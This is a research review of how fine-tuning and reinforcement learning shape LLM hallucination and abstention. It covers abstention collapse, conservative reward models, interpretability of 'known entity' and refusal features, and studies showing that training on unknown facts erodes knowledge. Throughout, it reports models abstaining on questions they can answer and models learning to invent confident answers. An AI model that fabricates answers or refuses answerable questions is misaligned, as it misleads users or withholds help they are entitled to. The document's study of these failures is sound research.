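A reward with a sensible break-even point can still produce a model that abstains far too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" under the same +1, 0 and −1 rewards. Early in training, most of the response groups that shape abstention contain only errors and abstentions. Abstaining earns the higher reward in these groups, so the model abstains more, and its accuracy stagnates or falls.

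*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified class of models that training can drive the abstention rate close to 100%. The proof needs three conditions. Answering every training question must lose points on average, abstaining must be one of the responses that training can reinforce, and all questions must share part of the computation that decides between answering and abstaining. Training on the hard questions then shifts the shared part towards abstention, so the model abstains on the easy questions too.

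Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but once a model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor this penalty changes it much. If the model answers with probability a, the effects of both are proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when a is 0.0001.

Che and colleagues observed the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions designed to meet the first condition. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with the 7B version collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more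 than 6,000 steps.

They also found that GRPO, a common training method, can override the penalty a developer chose. GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When one response out of 64 is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's value becomes +7.9 if it is right and −7.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

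Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question, train a separate confidence estimate alongside it, and withhold low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. In the 1.5B model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The experiments cover one family of models and a restricted form of abstention, in which the first token determines whether the model answers. Kang and colleagues' models kept answering familiar questions under a penalty. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the collapse because its training data probably did not make answering everything a losing strategy. The risk of collapse therefore depends on training conditions, including the mix of easy and hard questions.

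### Reward models have gaps too

Nobody can check every long answer, such as a biography, by hand during training, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts how good a response to a given question is. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model also has to score responses involving facts it hasn't learned, and that its predictions should then follow the same rule.

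In one experiment, researchers trained two reward models to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. For both models, half of the familiar training examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct for the first model and all incorrect for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 1 and the second's approached 0, whether or not the answers were correct.

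A reward model can mistakenly reward false facts or penalize true ones, and these errors have different consequences. Suppose it should give +2 for each true fact in a biography and −3 for each false one. If it gives an invented birthplace +2, training encourages the writer model to invent more birthplaces. If it gives a true but obscure birthplace −3, the writer model learns to leave it out, which makes the biography shorter but not false. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

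The researchers made a reward model conservative by changing where its training responses came from. Their standard reward model learned from responses by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that often states true facts unknown to Llama 2 7B. These examples taught it that unfamiliar claims tend to deserve high scores. The conservative reward model learned from responses by Llama 2 7B. Since the reward model and the model that wrote the responses started from the same base model, facts unfamiliar to one were unfamiliar to the other, and the claims about them in the responses were mostly false. FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, labelled 10,000 examples for each reward model.

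| Share of facts that were true | Supervised fine-tuning | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

A model can raise the share of its claims that are true by saying less, but the model trained with the conservative reward still made at least as many true claims as the supervised model, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative-reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. One weakness of the experiment is that FActScore was used both to label the training data and to grade the results, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes.

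### How a network registers a familiar name

The blind-guess hypothesis requires a difference in how the model internally processes familiar and unfamiliar questions, which fine-tuning can connect to a response. Kang and colleagues examined only their models' outputs, but researchers who study the inside of networks have found a candidate for this difference.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were active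 on one group but not the other.

In the middle layers, Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguished known from unknown entities across all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not on Michael Jordan or "Yellow Submarine". They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were active more often on these. They acknowledge that their "known" and "unknown" labels are imperfect, because a model can guess facts about an entity it doesn't know or fail to recall facts about one it does.

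Next they changed the activations to see what these features do. They asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the network's weights reduced them sharply. Strengthening the same feature also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was about twice as large as the activations. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control refusal, but it does not show how much they contribute in normal use.

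The researchers found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Chat training seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal of familiarity. The features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature makes these heads attend less to the name.

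### Refusal by default?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When continuing plain text, as a base model would, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked as an assistant what sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

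Researchers attribute the model's apology for not knowing an answer to a set of "can't answer" features. The chat format itself seems to activate these features, so the model declines by default unless features for known entities and known answers suppress them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the suppressing features and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

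Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose the published cases from those successes.

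In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that could begin an abstention. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The difference was positive, favouring an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, and for as many as 41% in one model.

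Nguyen and colleagues then worked out how much each component of the network contributed to the difference. Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. Even when a model abstained, the contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers, then turned sharply towards abstaining. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of cases but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate wrongful answers.

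This doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Default" there means that the refusal features are active unless something suppresses them, and they can still act late. The two studies also used different models and methods, and many of the questions in the larger study were unanswerable for reasons other than an unknown name, such as a missing document. But we clearly can't assume that chat models in general refuse by default. How strongly a model tends to abstain probably depends on its fine-tuning, as Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest.

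### A familiar name and a missing fact

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less famous and co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to block the refusal, even though the model could not name a paper he wrote.

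Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models were tested on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each type in each field. Internal activations separated famous from invented names about as well as the test could measure, even in the smallest model. But under strict grading, that model gave a fully correct answer for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger ones did so for 2, 10 and 19. A small model can therefore distinguish famous names from invented ones even when it can't give reliable information about the people.

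Refusal training seems to have the same weakness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes associated hallucinations, which draw on what a model associates with the subject, as in the Karpathy case, from unassociated ones, which don't. A model trained to refuse 1,000 questions of the unassociated kind refused only 28% of new questions of the associated kind. The refusal rate was still only 33% after training on associated hallucinations. The paper's explanation is that the internal representations of associated hallucinations are too varied to share a pattern that the model could learn to refuse.

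These results only partly fit the blind-guess hypothesis. They support its central requirement, an internal signal of familiarity that fine-tuning can connect to "I don't know". But Kang and colleagues measure familiarity for whole questions, while the features respond mainly to names. The Karpathy question would count as unfamiliar by Kang and colleagues' score because the model gets it wrong, but the features respond to it more as they would to a familiar question. The model based its answer on what it had learned about Karpathy's field rather than guessing blindly. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar examples and that many real questions are partly familiar.

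Their evidence also comes from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and from versions of it fine-tuned for one task at a time. Current models are far larger and are fine-tuned on many tasks, with several rounds of reinforcement learning. They also recognise many more names, so a larger share of their errors is probably about subjects they partly know, and the hypothesis explains those errors least well.

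## Does fine-tuning on facts a model does not know make it hallucinate more?

The idea that fine-tuning could teach a model to make things up is older than ChatGPT. In *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao (2021) considered models that learn by imitating human experts, as models do in supervised fine-tuning. Experts often act on information that the recorded examples leave out. Suppose someone who has lived in Tavoria writes that its capital is New Carrow Bay, without explaining how they know. A model that doesn't know the capital imitates the writer best by guessing a town and naming it just as confidently.

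Gao argues from the identity P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), where x is the expert's text and h is the hidden information behind it. Sampling a text from P(x) is equivalent to drawing h at random from P(h), the model's distribution over what the hidden information might be, and then writing as if h were known to be true. Conversely, a model that has more information than the expert learns to write as if it lacked the extra information, which Gao considered less dangerous.

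John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a lecture on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he described a network as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training the model to answer a question about the genre teaches it to output what it knows. If the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman predicted that small models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more because they know less than ChatGPT.

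Goldberg (2023) explained the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and concluded that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". If a model hasn't already learned the fact in a training answer, it may just memorise that question and answer, which does no harm. But developers want models to generalise from training examples, and a model that generalises from this one learns to make up answers.

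Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that training that updates all the weights can add the missing fact to the "graph", as pre-training does. The second was based on a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which supervised models hallucinated less than base models. That comparison doesn't show whether unfamiliar facts increase hallucination, because fine-tuning could reduce it overall even if the unfamiliar examples increase it. A test has to vary the share of unfamiliar facts and keep the rest of the training the same.

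### Sorting facts before training

Gekhman and colleagues ran such a test on PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model, and updated all its parameters. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns facts from the database Wikidata into questions with fixed wording, such as "Where was [E] educated?". They randomly picked 12 of its 24 relations for training and testing. They dropped five of the other 12 because they were too similar to the training relations. Place of death, for example, may draw on the same knowledge as place of birth. They used the remaining seven to test whether any harm spreads to relations not used in training.

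No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions, so a model could not answer a test question by memorising the training set. The researchers also avoided invented facts. A false birthplace for Barack Obama would contradict what the model already knows, and facts about invented people would leave out the common case in which the model knows the name but not the fact.

They then used SliCK to label every question according to how the base model answered it:

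1. Build ten prompts for each relation, each containing four solved questions of the same type, and add the question to be labelled.
2. For each prompt, take one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Compare all 170 answers with the correct one, counting only exact matches.
4. Assign the question to one of four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of training questions |
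|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 34% |

If greedy decoding produced New Carrow Bay under some of the ten prompts and Port Alder under the others, the capital of Tavoria would be classified as MaybeKnown. A real example is the capital of Toledo District in Belize. PaLM 2-S sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital.

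Exact matching can reject good answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 paraphrased the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than it. If a model consistently used a different name for the right place, exact matching could therefore lead researchers to label that fact Unknown.

### The harm comes late

Each fine-tuning set contained 6,142 questions, and the researchers varied the share that were Unknown. They trained every model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it answered all its training questions correctly. They also recorded results for early stopping, which means ending training at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

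Models trained on more Unknown questions had lower test accuracy at every stage, and the gap widened as training continued. But the size of the training set was fixed, so more Unknown questions also meant fewer Known ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the Unknown questions from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with the Unknown questions did worse than those trained without them, and the difference grew with the share of Unknown questions. Long training on Known questions alone reduced accuracy very little, so the length of training can't explain the drop by itself.

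The timing follows from models learning the Known questions faster than the Unknown ones. At the early-stopping point, they answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues infer that language models struggle to acquire facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to use facts they already have. The difference in speed is partly due to how the questions were labeled, though, because a question that the base model already answers correctly needs little further training.

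A linear regression summarises the relationship, using results from every epoch and every mixture:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55% when the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Learning all the Unknown examples too subtracts 4.15 points, which leaves 36.4%. In the experiment, accuracy with this mixture fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula predicts the drop closely but underestimates both accuracies by about 2.4 points. The close match is partly luck, because the model had already learned a few Unknown examples when its accuracy peaked.

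The model memorised 3,071 new facts but answered about 440 fewer of the 10,481 test questions correctly, a drop of 4.2 points. It may also have lost facts that the test did not cover.

Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on the seven relations that were absent from training. The coefficients for those relations were +3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown examples, so learning the Unknown half of a mixed dataset lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. Training on unfamiliar locations can therefore make a model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns a general tendency to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. But the same result would be expected if memorising new facts disturbed stored facts in general, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

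### Which facts are worth training on?

The researchers next trained models on each category separately, and one on the natural mixture of all four. Each cell below gives test accuracy in per cent at early stopping, then after 50 epochs.

| Trained on | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
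| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

Long training on Unknown facts alone cut the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions from 95.6% to 55.8%, although the base model had answered all of these questions correctly under all ten prompts. Overall accuracy fell by 11.7 points. This understates the harm, because it combines a 13.6-point loss on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions with a 1.9-point gain on the other two categories, weighted by the number of test questions in each category. Perhaps accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions rose because long training on rarer answers moves probability away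 from the model's usual first guess, which was wrong on those questions to begin with.

The best training facts were those the base model got right only some of the time (MaybeKnown). Training on these instead of HighlyKnown facts raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. The natural mixture did equally well with early stopping but lost more accuracy in long training. Keeping only the facts a model knows best would therefore discard the most useful examples.

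In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training and learns mainly a style of response afterwards. Gekhman and colleagues agree that the knowledge comes from pre-training. But all these models learned the same answer format and differed in how well they used that knowledge, so fine-tuning must affect more than style.

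### Replacing the answers with "I don't know"

In another experiment, the researchers changed the target answer of every Unknown question in the half-Unknown dataset to "I don't know". They report accuracy on the questions each model chose to answer. The results below are converted to shares of all test questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
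| "I don't know" for Unknown, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.7. The relabelled model therefore scores lower under ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, but higher once the scoring deducts more than about a fifth of a point for each one.

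Accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% from early stopping to the end of training, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that relabelling seems to reduce the risk of overfitting. The share of all questions answered correctly still fell by 1.9 points because the model abstained more, compared with a fall of 4.2 points with the true answers. Since both versions used the same questions, most of the harm must have come from learning specific answers to them. Kang and colleagues' experiments on trivia questions also suggest this.

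### How good is the Unknown label?

The inference from these experiments depends on SliCK, which Gekhman and colleagues compared with another method, P(True). P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and used it to have models judge their own answers. Gekhman and colleagues always proposed the correct answer, and took a low score to mean that the model did not recognise it.

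When SliCK and P(True) labelled the same share of test questions Unknown, fine-tuned models answered far fewer of SliCK's Unknown questions correctly. SliCK became less accurate with fewer than ten prompts. The paper calls the comparison preliminary, and the design favours SliCK because both SliCK and the later test measure whether a model produces the right answer. P(True) measures whether a model recognises the right answer, and a model could recognise many facts it never produces.

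Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes improbable answers rarer. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 5%, and one wrong answer has the other 95%. At this temperature, the right answer's probability drops to about 0.28%, and the chance that it never appears in 160 samples is about 64%. SliCK labels a fact Unknown when the right answer never appears in the samples, so it would usually give this fact that label even though the base model assigns the answer a 5% probability.

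The WeaklyKnown results suggest that fine-tuning on a fact can do harm even when the model has some knowledge of it. The base model produced each of these answers at least once, yet long training on them cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%, about half the drop that Unknown facts caused. The harm may depend on how improbable the target answer was before training, whatever the reason for the low probability. However, the evidence is ambiguous because some correct WeaklyKnown answers were probably lucky guesses. For example, when asked for Scott McGrew's occupation, PaLM 2-S sampled both "musician" and the correct answer, "journalist", which is common enough to guess by chance.

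### A different effect from the one Schulman described

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with models that make up an answer when they lack the fact and should abstain. Gekhman and colleagues instead found a change in accuracy on questions that the base model could answer. Except in the relabelling experiment, their models never abstained, and they got nearly all the Unknown test questions wrong whatever the training data. Kang and colleagues' results support the original conjecture more directly, because their models made up answers or abstained depending on their training targets.

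Accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for hallucination in this design. The training facts could not help with the Unknown test questions, so differences between models had to come mostly from the Known ones, and the results by category support this. But a wrong answer to a Known question is not necessarily damage from fine-tuning, because Known includes the WeaklyKnown questions, all of which the model got wrong under greedy decoding before training.

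The experiments also used only one model and short answers, partly because labelling the dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model. They left out the other tasks that instruction tuning ordinarily includes, such as summarising and writing code. The serious damage appeared only many epochs after performance on the development set had peaked. Stopping early is an easy remedy when training on a single task, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well for a mixture of tasks that peak at different times.

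### Replications with LoRA

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights. It adds a product BA of two much thinner matrices to each chosen weight matrix W and trains only B and A. For a 4,000 by 14,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 1, the smallest setting, trains 18,000 numbers instead of 56 million. Because the original weights don't change, one might expect the model to keep the facts it already knew.

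In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions and sometimes refuse. They used a simplified SliCK to sort 21,036 questions into Unknown, MaybeKnown and HighlyKnown, then taught the model between one and 3,000 Unknown facts for ten epochs. In some runs they added paraphrases of each question, or one or ten HighlyKnown facts per new fact. The model learned nearly all the new facts in every run except the one with 3,000 new facts and ten HighlyKnown facts for each, where it learned 48%.

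The table below shows how many of the 2,732 HighlyKnown facts became Unknown, meaning the model no longer answered them correctly under any of ten prompts, and how many questions the model refused. The original model refused 3,189 questions, or 15%.

| New facts | HighlyKnown facts added | HighlyKnown facts lost | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 758 |
| 1 | 10 | 153 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 409 | 0 |
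| 10 | 100 | 512 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 314 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 618 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 802 | 1 |

Fine-tuning on ten new facts made the model lose 15% of what it had reliably known. Fine-tuning on a hundred caused a smaller loss, whereas in the PaLM experiments the losses grew steadily with the number of new facts.

The study has no run on HighlyKnown facts alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was due to novelty. Comparisons between runs with similar amounts of training data conflict. Among the runs with 10 or 11 examples, the one with only new facts lost more than twice as many old facts as the one with a single new fact. Among those with 100 or 110, the run with only new facts lost fewer. Some of the damage may therefore come from the training itself, which used a learning rate 100 times as high as in the main PaLM experiments. Pletenev and colleagues did not test whether early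 stopping, Gekhman and colleagues' easiest remedy, works for LoRA.

The results on refusals are closer to what Schulman had in mind. Training on a single new fact removed about three quarters of the refusals, and adding ten facts the model already knew removed the rest. Familiar facts evidently suppress refusals too, perhaps because every training example demonstrates answering rather than declining.

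Some of the adapters also repeated a few answers across many questions. In one run with ten new facts, the model answered "Alençon", a French town, in 9,393 cases, while the original model's most frequent correct answer accounted for 661. Repeated answers of this kind explained 29% of the HighlyKnown facts lost in the run with ten new facts and no additions. The effect was weaker with larger and more varied training sets. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that learning a new fact can raise the probability of its answer even in unrelated contexts.

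Pletenev and colleagues counted improvements as well as losses, and found more losses in most runs. Improvements outnumbered losses when they taught the model 3,000 new facts together with HighlyKnown ones. But those improvements include the training facts, which make up 14% of the questions, so they are weak evidence that other knowledge improved. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell as the number of new facts rose. In a smaller check on Mistral-7B, improvements exceeded losses after training on one new fact with added data. The model's overall quality still dropped at ten new facts, much as Llama's did.

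### Other replications

Kaplan and colleagues also trained models on Unknown facts, which they identified with a version of SliCK that uses 20 runs per question instead of 170. They chose their learning rate partly by how much hallucination the training induced, which implies that the effect appeared in their models too. In 2024, Ren and colleagues got results consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' using multiple-choice questions and fairly short training runs, so the effect is less likely to depend on exact matching or 50 epochs.

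The evidence extends beyond short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, both in long-form writing and, at the level of individual claims, in instruction data. In the long-form study, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on text from a pre-trained model and another on text from a version of that pre-trained model with access to retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, even though retrieval would normally make the training text more accurate. The documents probably introduced facts the model didn't know, a problem Schulman had predicted for small models that copy ChatGPT.

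## Why does learning new facts damage answers the model used to get right?

Long training on Unknown facts made Gekhman and colleagues' model fail many questions it had always answered correctly. The training questions were about other people and places, so the new facts didn't contradict its earlier answers. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for such losses.

One possible explanation is that the model gets into the habit of giving answers whether or not it has stored them, which is the danger Schulman described. If so, any set of Unknown facts should do about the same damage, regardless of what the names in it look like.

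Another possible explanation is limited capacity. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and once they hold nearly all the facts they can, storing a new fact means losing an old one. If this is the cause, the losses should affect all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new facts learned.

The last explanation is interference. A network represents similar things, such as two towns, by similar patterns of internal activation, so an adjustment that changes its answer about one town also shifts its answer about the other. The losses should therefore be concentrated among facts that resemble the new ones.

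These explanations are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues tested them by counting how many known facts a model loses. They did not measure how often it invents answers to questions it could never answer.

### The loss keeps pace with the learning

Their main model was the small, open Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts about four relations: the country of a place, the capital of a territory, the language of an artwork, and the country of origin of an artwork. They then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts about the same relations.

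In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model memorised the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, ending at 85% to 86% with the Unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

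Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. In the small model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts dropped from 64% to 43%. WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model never produces by greedy decoding under the test prompts, followed a different pattern. Fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%, while the mixture with Unknown facts left it at about 14%. Training on familiar facts can therefore also damage other knowledge the model has stored.

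### A million invented places

To tell the three explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some place names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random and always asked the same question, "Which country is X located in?"

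The model learned all the invented places, both those with name-like names and those with random identifiers, but the name-like ones did far more damage to its knowledge of real places. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels. A million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

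They also built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place name with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representations of each kind and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two patterns of activation that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
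|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step, as expected if interference is the cause. A shortage of capacity would not produce this pattern, because storing which country a place is in takes the same amount of information whatever the place's name looks like.

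But the experiment probably never came near the limit of the model's capacity. Picking one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so the answers for a million places take 7.6 million bits, or about 0.005 bits for each of the model's 1.5 billion parameters. The result shows that losses can occur long before a model is full, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is full.

### Milan, Bergadena and a shared memory

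Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has a key k, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer y has a direction u, and the more the network's output points in that direction, the more probable the answer. The memory W is a single matrix that adds up all the stored facts, and multiplying it by a key gives the score of each answer:

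W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score, so it answers "Italy" for Milan as long as Italy scores higher than every other country for Milan's key.

One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds the following to the matrix, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them:

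ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

Milan's facts are in the same matrix, so Milan's scores change too. For any answer y, the change is

η ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ stand for the inner product, which equals cosine similarity when the keys have length 1. The left-hand factor depends on the answers and is the same for every stored subject, so the right-hand factor determines which subjects the change affects.

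Suppose training raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 5 for the new place. For Milan, the same training raises it by 5 times the similarity of the two places' keys. With the average similarities from the table, that is 3.55 if the new place is name-like and 2.25 if it is an identifier. If Italy was ahead by 3 for Milan before training, learning the name-like place makes the model answer "Greece" for Milan, while learning the identifier leaves "Italy" ahead.

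For many new facts, Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions of a key, and S is the number of new facts times their mean squared similarity to the old subject. Because g is a decreasing function, forgetting becomes more likely as S grows and less likely as m grows. This agrees with the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts if their right answers have smaller leads.

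The rule orders the four kinds of name correctly when the number of facts is fixed, but it does badly when the number varies. From the table's similarities, S is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers, because 0.45 squared is about 0.2. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000, even if all the keys were identical to the old one. The rule therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they cause a drop of at most about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is similarity that all representations in the layer share, with little effect on the answers.

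Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts orderings. Its derivation assumes that no two new facts have the same answer and that no new fact shares its answer with the old one. Both assumptions are false when a million places share a short list of countries. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, but in their measurements the representations of held-out subjects moved by about 11% during training on name-like places and about 5% during training on identifiers.

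### Could a narrower habit explain the same result?

The model saw as many unknown facts in the form of identifiers as in the form of names, so Kaplan and colleagues think a purely behavioural account cannot easily explain the difference. The difference is evidence against a habit that applies to every question. But networks apply what they learn, including habits, mainly to inputs that resemble the training inputs.

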